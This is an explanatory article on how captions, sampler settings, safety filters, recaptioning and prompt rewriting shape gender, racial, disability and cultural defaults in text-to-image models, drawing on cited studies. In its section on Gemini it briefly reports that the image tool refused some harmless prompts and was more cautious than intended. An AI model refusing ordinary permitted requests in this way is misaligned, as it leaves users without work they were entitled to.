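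The benchmark can't show how common such defaults are, because it includes only the 1,831 scenes, out of 4,705 candidates, in which Qwen-Image had already shown one. In a broader survey of 103 models, *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose models had become less biased between 2022 and 2024. But they used prompts for random objects and measured things like unrequested extras in the picture, so their finding isn't evidence that models have become less biased in how they depict people.

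### The sampler changes the default too

A finished model can have more than one default, depending on the settings of its sampler, the program that turns noise into a picture. Changing these settings can change who appears even though the model's weights stay the same.

The setting with the clearest effect is guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the sampler compares the model's prediction with the prompt to its prediction without one, and exaggerates the difference. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, write the strength of this exaggeration as w, here called g to avoid confusion with the share of women. Put in terms of probabilities, guidance makes the share of pictures with attribute a roughly proportional to

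p(a | prompt) × [p(a | prompt) / p(a)]^g

When the guidance strength g is 0, the model samples from the distribution of images it learned for the prompt. As g increases, the model is more likely to produce images with features that are more typical of the prompt than of pictures in general.

In the mechanics example, women account for 4.8% of the unmarked captions. If women are 45% of people in the training pictures overall, guidance at g = 1, a mild setting, cuts their share of mechanics to about 0.3%. This calculation is idealised, because it treats gender as the only difference between the pictures and real samplers follow the formula only approximately. But it shows how guidance could turn a default that leans male into one that is almost entirely male, as in three of Stable Diffusion's four sets of mechanics. Guidance does less to explain the white default for "a person", because pictures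 matching such a general prompt should differ little from pictures of people overall.

Roos and colleagues trained small models on data with a known bias, including handwritten digits that mostly had a particular background colour and face photographs in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The models exaggerated these links when guidance was strong, but the links became weaker than in the data when guidance was weak and, in some cases, there were few steps.

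The number of steps had a similar effect. Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the steps from 6 to 250. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps. The number of women therefore varied almost fourfold, from 13 to 51 in every thousand pictures. A score for picture quality levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so the extra steps reduced variety without making the pictures much better.

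A sampler that takes few steps may make larger errors early on, pushing some pictures away from the most typical result before later steps clean them up. Adding fresh noise during sampling also changed the bias, but only when the noise was added while the biased feature was forming.

Even with the best setting, only about 5% of the lawyers were women. Seshadri and colleagues found 27.6% women in their sample of LAION's lawyer pictures, and 8.0% when they gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the same portrait prompt. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but changing the number of steps would fall far short of closing that gap. Roos and colleagues say that sampling settings can reduce a bias but not remove it.

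Sampling and captions are best seen as joint causes of the model's default. During sampling, guidance can only exaggerate a difference the model has already learned between "mechanic" pictures and pictures in general, and uneven marking in the captions makes that difference larger.

Seshadri and colleagues found only a small amplification when they used captions as prompts, but this doesn't rule out the sampler as a cause. They used hundreds of different captions, some with details that suggest a woman and others with details that suggest a man. Guidance would push these in opposite directions, and the effects would partly cancel out, whereas it always pushes a short prompt repeated 500 times in the same direction.

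None of these studies changed the captions and retrained the model. A direct test would train two models on the same pictures, one with the original captions and one with the gender words removed, and sample both with the same settings. If uneven marking matters as much as the odds formula implies, the model trained without gender words should draw more women when asked for a mechanic, though its users could no longer ask for a female one.

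## What happens when captions use euphemisms, sexualised terms or substituted words?

A caption can mislead a model even when it mentions what the picture shows. The caption's writer may have chosen a softer word, such as "curvy" for a fat woman. Pornographic sites may use an ordinary word like "Latina" so often that the model learns much of the word's meaning from their pictures. Or the dataset's software may have replaced a name with "person". In all these cases, a user who later types the word doesn't get the pictures they had in mind.

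### One thing under several names

Suppose that 1,000 training pictures show fat women. The authors write "fat" under 100 of them, "curvy" under 300, and nothing about size under the rest. Another 700 captions use "curvy" for slim women with wide hips. A model that had learned these pairs perfectly would follow

p(image | "curvy woman") = 0.3 × p(image | fat woman called curvy) + 0.7 × p(image | slim woman called curvy)

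and draw a fat woman three times in ten. The prompt "fat woman" would always produce a fat woman, but the model would have learned how to draw her from only a tenth of the relevant pictures.

If only a tenth of pictures of fat women have "fat" in their captions, that tenth is unlikely to be a random sample. If 60 of every 100 such captions come from diet adverts, six in ten pictures that a model generates of a "fat woman" will look like a diet advert, even though such adverts make up only 6% of all pictures of fat women.

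Euphemisms for death and violence can make captions ambiguous. "Grandfather at rest" could describe a man in an armchair or a man in a coffin, and an "incident" could be a shooting or a burst pipe. Old and new terms for disability also coexist on the web. A library that replaces a subject heading can redirect readers from the old term to the new one, but captions have no such redirects, so "handicapped", "disabled" and "differently abled" each stay attached to a separate set of pictures.

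Neighbouring words resolve some of the confusion. Training on pictures of curvy roads does little harm to the images a model generates for "curvy woman", because the model processes the whole phrase. The confusion remains when the same phrase is used with both meanings.

Direct measurements of euphemism in captions are scarce. To measure it, researchers would have to label pictures for something like body size without looking at the captions, then count the words the captions used. The numbers above are invented, and the claim that euphemisms divide a model's examples is an inference from how models learn.

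The closest figures are for objects with many names. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) searched the captions of three web-scraped collections for objects that blind people use, such as guide canes and Braille displays, and for everyday objects such as keys. On average, a name for a disability object appeared 16 to 17 times less often than a name for an everyday object.

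This average exaggerates how rarely captions mention disability objects. The researchers searched for about 15 names for each kind of disability object but only two for each kind of everyday object, and some of the 15 may be rare. The gap shrinks to roughly twofold when mentions are counted by kind of object instead of by name.

CLIP also had more trouble with disability objects than with everyday ones. When 25 versions of the model chose from 20 possible names for each object, they were correct for 58.9% of everyday objects and 41.8% of disability objects in uncluttered videos. The gap stayed about the same as training datasets grew. It sometimes narrowed when Massiceti and colleagues gave CLIP five example pictures of each object instead of its name, which suggests that part of the problem is a weak link between the object and its name.

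### When pornographic sites supply the captions

In September 2021, Birhane and colleagues typed ordinary words into a search page for LAION-400M. "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela", the Spanish word for grandmother, all returned pictures from pornographic websites. The search page used CLIP to find matching pictures, so the results could reflect CLIP's associations instead of the captions. The researchers therefore also searched the captions for three words and counted how many of the matching image-caption pairs had a sexual term in the caption or the web address. The last column shows how many of these pairs LAION's own software had labelled unsafe or uncertain.

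| Word | Captions | With a sexual term | Of these, labelled unsafe or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 21% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 62% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 41% |

Birhane and colleagues concluded that LAION's labels were unreliable, but their own list of terms included "hot" and "adult". If their program looked for these letters anywhere, it would also have counted "photo", "hotel" and a nun costume in adult sizes. They also give no figure for a neutral word such as "man", so their percentages may be too high. "Latina" is the strongest case because LAION's image-based software gave the same result as the word count more often than not.

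A small number of sexual pictures can make up most of the pictures captioned with a word if their captions use it much more often than other captions do. Suppose that 980,000 ordinary pictures and 20,000 pornographic ones show Latina women. People who caption ordinary pictures seldom have a reason to mention ethnicity, so they use "Latina" in 1% of their captions, or 9,800. Pornographic sites sort their pictures by ethnicity and use the word in half of their captions, or 10,000. Just over half of the pictures captioned "Latina" are then pornographic, although only 2% of all the pictures are.

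Birhane and colleagues also found harmless pictures whose captions added sexual or offensive tags to an otherwise normal description. Removing sexual pictures would leave these captions in place.

Later datasets contain less explicit text. *Who's in and who's out?* reports a check of about 400,000 pairs that remained after DataComp's filter for sexual material. The researchers read the captions from websites classed as sexual or violent and found 211 explicit ones, of which only 11 passed the CLIP filter. They estimate that 250,000 to 450,000 explicit captions got through in the full collection, about one in ten thousand of the pairs DataComp kept. The true number is probably higher, since they read only English captions from those sites and did not look at the pictures.

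There is some evidence that harmless captions about women still lead to sexual pictures. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) used 4,614 captions from Conceptual Captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion. The model's safety checker flagged 36 of the resulting images. Women appeared in 35% of the original photographs but accounted for 52% of the flagged cases. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, or the checker may flag images of women more readily. Reward tuning can also make pictures more sexual, whatever the captions contain.

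### When software replaces the words

Conceptual Captions shows how a dataset can itself change the meaning of a word. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) explain in *Conceptual Captions* that their software looked up each name in Google's database of people, places and things and replaced it with a general term. It also deleted proper-noun modifiers, numbers, dates and places. A caption that read "Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart attend the premiere" and also gave a film, a festival and a date became "actors attend the premiere at festival". In an example from Google's blog post about the dataset, *Conceptual Captions* (2018), "Italian cuisine" became "cuisine".

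The builders had good reason to do this, because they wanted to train models that describe pictures, and such models can produce the wrong names. One trained on the original text described a concert by the Australian singer Jimmy Barnes as Justin Bieber performing at the Billboard Music Awards.

The software turned "A Pakistani worker helps to clear the debris" into "a worker helps to clear the debris". For a text-to-image model, this picture now counts as an example of "worker", which makes the default for that word more varied, but the model loses an example of "Pakistani".

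Some replacements also pair a word with the wrong pictures. A caption about two sculptures by the artist Duncan McKellar became "sculptures by person adorn trees outside the derelict offices", so "person" now accompanies a picture of sculptures. The meaning of "actor" probably becomes narrower, because only actors famous enough for Google's database receive the label, and photographers often take their pictures on red carpets.

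It is unclear how much replacing names in captions affects a trained generator. Garcia and colleagues report that neutral words such as "person" tended to make Stable Diffusion generate white men. In the sample they checked by hand, neutral prompts produced 47.4% men and 35.5% women, and 54.0% of people had lighter skin. Of the people they labelled in Conceptual Captions, 63.6% were men and 79.7% had lighter skin, so the generated pictures were less lopsided than the photographs. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, whose builders did not replace names, so the experiment can't show what replacement does.

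### How filters remove harmless pictures

Filters meant to remove sexual or violent material can also change what a model draws for ordinary words. OpenAI tested this by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on data without the pictures its software had classed as violent or sexual. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the version trained on the full data drew more men than women for "a ceo", and the version trained on filtered data drew almost only men.

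OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2's training data checked only the pictures, but removing a picture also removes its caption. After filtering, "woman" appeared 14% less often in the captions and "man" 6% less often. OpenAI suspects that the data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men and that the filter itself may have been biased. The company had also set the filter to err towards removing too much. The filter removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures broke no rule.

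The overall loss of women is too small to explain the result for "a ceo". If women had been 30% of the pictured chief executives, removing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would have lowered the women's share only to 28%. Either the filter must have removed women executives at a much higher rate than women in general, or the generator must have amplified a small change.

OpenAI compensated by giving the remaining pictures different weights in training. A classifier estimated how likely each picture was to come from the unfiltered data rather than the filtered data. A picture with a probability of 0.8 was four times as likely to come from the unfiltered data, so it counted four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values, and a model trained further on the weighted data behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered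 data. But counting a picture four times adds no variety, and the method can't restore a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely.

Keyword lists filter images by the words in their captions. A list that bans "lesbian" because the word is common on pornographic sites also removes a wedding photograph captioned "lesbian couple cutting the cake". *Who's in and who's out?* cites earlier research showing that the banned-word list for C4, a large collection of web text, removed mentions of marginalised groups more often than other text.

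CLIP filtering produces a similar pattern without a word list, even though CLIP was not trained to detect offensive text. When the researchers repeated DataComp's filtering on 12.8 million pairs, captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" were filtered out far more often than captions with other identity words. One likely reason is that sexual orientation is rarely visible, so "gay rights lawyer" matches a portrait less well than "lawyer in grey suit" and gets a lower score. The researchers also warn that captions about different groups may come from websites whose alt text differs in quality.

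The filter also widened the gap between men and women. Among about 11,000 pictures with one face, face-analysis software counted 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. But the filter did not favour every majority group. By the researchers' estimate of race, pictures of Black people passed most often, and pictures of Latino people passed more often than those of white people.

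Caption filters may even favour euphemisms. Sharma and colleagues discarded captions that their software rated as strongly positive or negative, which would probably exclude "dead man in coffin" but might let "grandfather at rest" through.

### Why "disabled" produces a wheelchair

Disability is a useful test of how much captions can explain because models depict it so uniformly. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, in which models kept producing the same reductive image for each disability. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares images of "a person with a disability" with images of people who were blind, deaf or had a mobility impairment. In both models tested, the general prompt produced images closest to those of mobility impairment, and this tendency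 was stronger in Stable Diffusion XL than in DALL·E 3.

The largest study, *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026), covers 119,680 pictures from 17 models. A program sorted the pictures into ten groups by appearance, and wheelchairs dominated two of them. The published shares imply that those two groups held about 73% of the pictures for "disabled" but only about 15% of those for "impaired". The groups are rough, and machines did all the labelling. Still, two words that can mean nearly the same thing gave very different pictures, as one would expect if the models had learned each word from the captions that used it. "Impaired" also occurs in phrases like "hearing impaired" and "impaired driving". Lichtenberg and colleagues didn't examine training captions, so the explanation that captions caused the difference is an inference.

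If captions mention disability more often for wheelchair users than for other disabled people, a model could learn to show disabled people in wheelchairs by default, even from a representative set of photographs. RetailWire, citing research from the Business Disability Forum, reports that fewer than one in ten disabled people use a wheelchair. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures of disabled people, 100 might show wheelchair users. If captions mention disability for half of those 100 and for 2% of the rest, they mention it for 50 pictures with a wheelchair and 18 without. Wheelchairs then appear in 74% of the pictures whose captions mention disability. Guidance during sampling would push that share close to 100% in generated images, because wheelchairs are rare in pictures overall.

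But the photographs aren't representative. The same research suggests that advertisers overuse pictures of people using wheelchairs and mobility scooters, and better captions can't add the missing pictures. CLIP filtering may make the imbalance worse. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website in the DataComp study. In Lichtenberg and colleagues' results, the two wheelchair groups also matched disability prompts best, with average CLIP scores of 0.24 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the others. A filter that keeps only high scores would therefore tend to keep a picture of a wheelchair user captioned "disabled man" and drop a portrait with the same caption but no visible sign of disability.

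Some of the default comes from what users want. A wheelchair is an easy way to make a disability visible, and participants in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) wanted the people in the pictures to "look" disabled. This sometimes led them to reinforce stereotypes.

Tian and colleagues asked three people to compare generated pictures of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder with pictures of people with physical or sensory disabilities. For Stable Diffusion XL, the raters judged the picture of the mental disorder more negative in 46 of 48 comparisons. Captions probably contribute. These disorders have no visible sign, so an author has little reason to write "depression", for example, under a photograph of someone with the condition enjoying lunch. But someone illustrating an article about depression needs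 a picture that readers will recognise, such as a person with their head in their hands.

For Bennett, Kane and Harrington's *Toward Community-Led Evaluations* (2025), 21 people with a range of disabilities and health conditions wrote and edited prompts in their own preferred terms, but rewording the prompts was largely ineffective. People who write alt text may seldom use those terms, which would leave the model with few pictures to learn them from. A shortage of varied photographs would have the same effect, however well people captioned them.

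## Do machine-written captions and rewritten prompts close the gaps?

Most developers now have a vision-language model write new captions for their training images, and use these instead of the original web captions or alongside them. Recaptioning adds far more detail to the training text, but the captioning model has habits of its own. The new captions also tend to be long, and a generator trained only on long captions does badly with the short prompts people type.

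### How OpenAI recaptioned its pictures

The method became standard after OpenAI used it for DALL-E 3 in 2023. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues list what human captions commonly omit: objects such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, their colours and sizes, and any text in the picture. Some captions had little to do with the picture. One photograph of a quilt and an iron had the alt text "is he finished...just about!"

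The team first trained a captioner, a language model that predicts a caption piece by piece from CLIP's numerical summary of a picture. Because it learned from ordinary image-text pairs, it left out details much as people do. The team therefore trained one version further on a small set of captions that described only the main subject, and another on long captions that also covered the background, visible text, style and colours. For the quilt, the first version wrote "a quilt with an iron on it", while the second wrote several sentences about patchwork, pastel strips and steam.

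Betker and colleagues trained three image generators on the same pictures: one with only the original captions, one with 95% short synthetic captions, and one with 95% long synthetic captions. They then generated 50,000 images with each and used CLIP to score how well the images matched their prompts. Both kinds of synthetic caption improved scores slightly when the prompts were original captions, and much more when the prompts were long descriptions. In a further test of long captions, a 95% share scored higher than 80% or 90%, so DALL-E 3 used 95%. The other 5% were human-written captions, included because the generator might otherwise learn the captioner's quirks, such as starting every caption with "a".

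CLIP is a poor measure of some of the omissions on OpenAI's list, because it is barely sensitive to where things are. Betker and colleagues' own examples are more informative. DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "underneath", which they blame on a captioner that was unreliable about positions. The captioner also invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL-E 3 then had trouble drawing particular species on request. Two captions for one of their sample pictures contradict each other about the rhubarb, which is liqueur in the short caption and "waiting to be pickled" in the long one.

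### What newer recipes add

Leading developers seldom publish their training data or test one change at a time. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) at Princeton did both for *i1*, an open generator with three billion parameters. For their experiments, they took 168 million pictures from 12 public datasets and had Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, write one long caption for each picture. When they compared five captioners of different sizes and generations on the same pictures, the choice substantially affected how well the resulting generators followed prompts.

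Companies often give their captioners more specific tasks. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) describes a captioner that produces captions of several lengths, from tags to detailed descriptions, and is told to include any visible text. The captioner also receives information that came with the picture, so it can name public figures and landmarks. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the captioner for Qwen-Image, another open generator, records the image's style and any watermark separately from the description. This helps keep the generator from treating a watermark as part of the subject.

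Alt text can affect such a model even if none of its words remain in the captions. Before writing new captions, the Z-Image team discarded pictures whose original alt text matched them poorly. The picture of a woman in a headset with the alt text "Contact support" would probably be discarded.

Better captions improve counting and the matching of attributes to objects. In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3 on different captions and tested it on GenEval, a set of short prompts for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions. Adding long synthetic captions to alt text raised the counting score from 58.3 to 68.9 out of 100, and the score for giving each object the right attribute from 40.2 to 52.0. The position score rose only from 17.4 to 21.4. Synthetic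 captions provide little training on things the captioner seldom mentions, and captions written by GPT-4 still contain few counts and hardly any negation.

The training images matter as much as the captions for teaching a model to render text. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate generator on each of their datasets, and only the one trained on a dataset of text-rich images produced good lettering.

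### Names that only the alt text contains

Someone who posts a photograph of an iguana probably knows it is an iguana, while a hired annotator or a captioning model may write "lizard". Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Meta designed *Altogether* to keep such knowledge in captions. Annotators started from the alt text of about 23,000 pictures, then corrected and extended it in two rounds. "Common iguana, 06/01/2004" became a sentence about an iguana with a grey head and green body climbing a branch. Xu and colleagues then trained a captioner to revise a picture's alt text in the same way.

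Without alt text, this captioner called a great grey owl a northern saw-whet owl. When the alt text gave the right name, the captioner used it. When the alt text was "a bird and a dog", it left out the dog, which wasn't in the picture. But when Xu and colleagues gave it alt texts taken at random from other pictures, its captions matched the images less well than when it had no alt text.

They also trained CLIP models on five billion pictures with different captions. The table shows the percentage of test images that some of these models classified correctly.

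| Training captions | Ten everyday categories | Bird species | Aircraft models | Average of 26 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 93.1 | 66.5 | 27.9 | 59.3 |
| Synthetic, from the picture alone | 88.6 | 14.8 | 4.9 | 44.5 |
| Synthetic, from picture and alt text | 90.4 | 47.7 | 14.7 | 53.8 |
| 85% alt text, 15% synthetic from both | 92.7 | 67.0 | 25.6 | 60.4 |

Captions written from the picture alone did little harm to recognition of everyday things, but they cut accuracy on bird species by more than three quarters. Accuracy probably also falls for regional dishes, festivals and ceremonial dress. A local web author can name these, but a general captioner may describe ceremonial dress as "a colourful costume". The tests don't cover these subjects, so this is an inference from the bird results.

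Xu and colleagues got the best results for generators with about 100% synthetic captions, as long as the captioner had seen the alt text. They attribute the difference from classifiers to the task, since a generator needs captions that account for every detail of the picture, while a classifier has to pick one name from a huge vocabulary.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the contrast. The bird test requires names, but the generators only had to produce pictures that CLIP scored as a good match for a prompt. A generator could do well on long descriptions of feathers and branches and still fail to draw a saw-whet owl when someone types only that name.

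The best share of synthetic captions also differs between studies. Lai and colleagues found that CLIP did best with roughly equal amounts of alt text and short synthetic captions, and that their generator's GenEval score peaked when half of its captions were synthetic. But they agree that alt text contains information that synthetic captions lack. In a sample of 17,500 pictures, alt text mentioned more distinct entities than any kind of synthetic caption they tried.

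### How captioners describe people

Recaptioning could correct the habit of naming women's gender more often than men's, which skews "mechanic" further toward men than the pictures do. In the earlier example, women were 10% of the pictured mechanics but only 4.8% of those captioned just "mechanic". A captioner that named women's and men's gender equally often would bring that share back to 10%. Calling everyone a "person" would do the same, but the generator would then have to learn the word "woman" elsewhere. Both approaches change only the captions, so women would still be 10% of the pictured mechanics.

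Either rule works only if the captioner applies it evenly. Zeng and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL with only "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph", so whether and how it mentions gender, race and disability depends on its training.

Several models seem to sensibly avoid guessing gender when an image doesn't show it. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four models pictures of workers whose gender was impossible to see. When asked what the worker was doing, two Qwen models and InternVL used "the person" or a similarly neutral term almost every time. LLaVA guessed more often, usually male, and did so for 57% of the cleaners.

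But when the models had to choose between male and female, all four called the hairdressers male in 88–97% of pictures, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. A developer who requires a gender field in each record would therefore get mostly male labels for ambiguous figures, while free descriptions would leave their gender unspecified. These are small models, none newer than early 2025, and larger captioners may guess differently.

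Longer captions also give a model more chances to describe men and women differently. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared MS-COCO's human captions with three sets of machine-enriched captions for the same pictures. The longest set, written by GPT-4 with vision, mentioned 61.7% of the objects present, compared with 42.6% for the human captions. But the difference in how often captions mentioned the same object in pictures of men and in pictures of women grew from 7.0 to 24.9 points. GPT-4's captions were much more likely to mention a handbag in a picture of a man than in a picture of a woman, while the human captions showed almost no difference. This looks like the familiar habit of mentioning what is unusual, though the study doesn't establish the cause.

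About one in five of these captions also mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. They were roughly fifteen times as long as the human captions, so they had much more room for error. One human caption described a girl sitting at a table with sandwiches and milk. The machine-written caption added a man on a couch and suggested that the two were a family. Crowd workers had made similar guesses about bosses and parents in Flickr30K, but a captioning model can make them for every picture in a collection.

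A captioner might avoid identity labels by describing only what it sees, which is what most of the blind people Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted human describers to do. But readers can still infer gender from such descriptions. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to use each of 316 physical descriptions for a woman, a man or a non-binary person. For 53% of the descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", the ratings were significantly higher for one gender.

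An image generator relies less on inference, because it trains on the pictures themselves. If captions replace "woman" with "person with long hair and a defined waist", the generator can still learn what the people look like. But it gets fewer examples of the word "woman", so users who type that word may get a narrower range of women, which is the same problem that euphemisms cause.

Disability poses a different problem for captioners that read the alt text. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) tested 15 models with pairs of prompts, one neutral and one that mentioned a disability. Mentioning a disability made the descriptions more speculative, more negative and more focused on what the person supposedly lacked. Passing the alt text to the captioner, as *Altogether* does, may therefore preserve the word "disabled" but add a story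 of hardship that the picture doesn't show.

Comparable measurements for race are hard to find. A captioning model could at least apply a uniform rule, such as mentioning everyone's skin tone, more easily than people can, since three more words per person take little extra computation. It would still make mistakes, and across billions of pictures they would be systematic.

### Why short prompts need rewriting

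Most people write short prompts, such as "a red bicycle". Zeng and colleagues measured how badly short prompts suit a generator trained on paragraph-long captions. They trained generators on different mixes of long and short synthetic captions, then tested them on GenEval's short prompts, on the same prompts repeated twelve times, and on versions that a language model had expanded. Scores range from 0 to 1.

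| Share of long captions in training | Short prompts | Repeated 12 times | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Repetition adds no information, so the jump from 0.17 to 0.49 suggests that length alone was a large part of the problem. Expansion did even better, and Zeng and colleagues concluded that developers should train on long captions and expand users' prompts.

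The mismatch in length may also explain why alt text helped Apple's generator. On GenEval's short prompts, the generator scored 59.1 when trained only on long captions, 62.3 when trained on alt text, and 67.4 when trained on a mixture of the two. But it scored 66.1 when trained only on short synthetic captions, so much of the gain from adding alt text may have come from including some short captions.

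Expansion is a form of prompt rewriting, and the rewriter must make up the details that the user left open. Write r for a rewritten prompt and a for an attribute such as gender:

p(a | user's prompt) = Σᵣ p(r | user's prompt) × p(a | r)

Suppose someone asks for a mechanic 100 times. The rewriter adds "he" to 70 prompts and "she" to 10, and leaves gender open in 20. If the generator follows the pronouns and draws a woman for 5% of the open prompts, the user gets 11 women, 10 of them because the rewriter added "she". The generator's default affects only the prompts that leave gender open, and these may be rare if the rewriter's job is to be as specific as possible.

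OpenAI's instructions to GPT-4, which Betker and colleagues print in full, include an example of a rewritten prompt. The user asks for "a man holding a sword", and the example rewrite describes "a pale figure with long white hair" in a dark forest. The user hadn't specified the man's skin, his hair, the place or the light. Zeng and colleagues' simpler instruction requires only a descriptive paragraph that keeps all the items in the original prompt, and sets no limits on what the rewriter adds.

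Some developers train their image generators to work well with a prompt rewriter. The Z-Image team, for example, trained its generator further on captions that its prompt enhancer had expanded. This makes rewriting harder to treat as optional, because the generator has been trained on prompts in the enhancer's style.

### What rewriters add to "a living room in Finland"

Commercial systems usually rewrite prompts without showing the new text in their web interfaces, and most users can't switch the rewriting off. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined three systems that let programmers see the rewritten text: DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026.

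They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects such as housing, work, religion and advertising. Each had one English version that named no place, such as "a living room", and 31 versions that each named a country or region and were written in a language spoken there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. That made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

Their Contextual Markedness Score measures how far naming a place changes the rewritten prompt. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, e, and the score is

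1 − cos(e for the plain prompt, e for the prompt with a place)

A score of 0 means that the two rewritten prompts have the same meaning, according to the model. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Prompts in Finnish about Finland reached 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa also scored high. So the rewriters treat "a living room" as nearly the same request as "a living room in the US".

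The ranking partly reflects language. American and British prompts were in English, like the plain prompts, while most others were translated at least once, which can change the wording for reasons unrelated to culture. A high score also isn't necessarily bad, since a living room in Cairo may well look different from one in Chicago.

Urman and colleagues therefore also looked at which words the rewriters added. They identified the ten most distinctive words for each place and calculated the share of its prompts that contained at least one. For Swiss and Nordic places, the share was 77–96%. "Snow", "pine" and "birch" appeared in Finnish prompts about advertising and politics, and Swiss prompts often mentioned chalets and fondue. Prompts for Egypt mentioned pyramids and hieroglyphs, and those for Mexico mentioned sombreros and cacti. A user who names a country to avoid an American default may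 get tourist stereotypes instead.

To test whether the rewriting changed the images, the researchers gave the original prompts and GPT Image's rewritten versions to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts. They used the prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English, and had a vision-language model describe the images. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped images, with kangaroos for Australia and pubs for the United Kingdom. For India, the generators drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

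Because the generators and settings stayed the same, the added words must have caused the difference. The test covers only one company's rewriter and four countries, though a smaller test on Switzerland also found an effect beyond that of language. The larger test doesn't measure how much of the stereotyping in finished products comes from rewriting. In the three commercial systems, 33–46% of the pictures' distinctive features were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts, so more than half were distinctive only in the pictures.

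### Gemini's diverse Nazi soldiers

A rewriter can also counteract a generator's defaults. Google seems to have tried this in February 2024, when its Gemini app began making pictures of people with a model called Imagen 2. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were soon outraged by pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by an apparent refusal to show white people. Google paused the feature within weeks of its launch (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

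Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini's image generation to show a range of people. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

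Raghavan doesn't say whether "tuning" meant changing the prompts or the model, but added words in the prompts are the likelier explanation. Photographs of Nazi soldiers overwhelmingly show white men, so Imagen 2 is very unlikely to have learned from its training pictures to vary the soldiers' ethnicity, whatever the captions mentioned. An instruction to add various ethnicities to prompts about people would produce the images that users complained about.

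An instruction to add an ethnicity whenever a prompt lacks one fails because people leave out race for different reasons. Someone who asks for an engineer hasn't decided on the engineer's race, while someone who asks for a Nazi soldier leaves out race because the rest of the prompt makes it obvious. The instruction treats both requests alike. To tell them apart, the rewriter has to infer what the user took for granted, which is the same information that caption writers leave out.

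Adding words to prompts has a practical advantage, since a company can change or remove them in an afternoon without retraining the model. But without retraining, the generator's default stays the same. If someone runs the model without the rewriter, it will draw mechanics and engineers as it did before, unless its developer has also trained it to draw them differently.

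## What can reward tuning change in principle?

Unlike prompt rewriting, reward tuning changes the generator itself. It requires no new photographs or captions, so it is an attractive way to fill the gaps that caption writers left. But without new photographs, the model trains only on images it generates.

### Keeping the best of several images

A reward model can improve results even without training. In best-of-N selection, the generator draws N images for a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If a share q of the generator's images has the feature the user wants, the chance that at least one of the N has it is

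1 − (1 − q)^N

In the earlier example, a model that had learned its captions perfectly drew women for 4.8% of "mechanic" prompts. At that rate, a set of 14 images has about an even chance of including at least one woman. If the generator draws something only once in a million tries, it has to produce about 693,000 images for an even chance of drawing it at least once.

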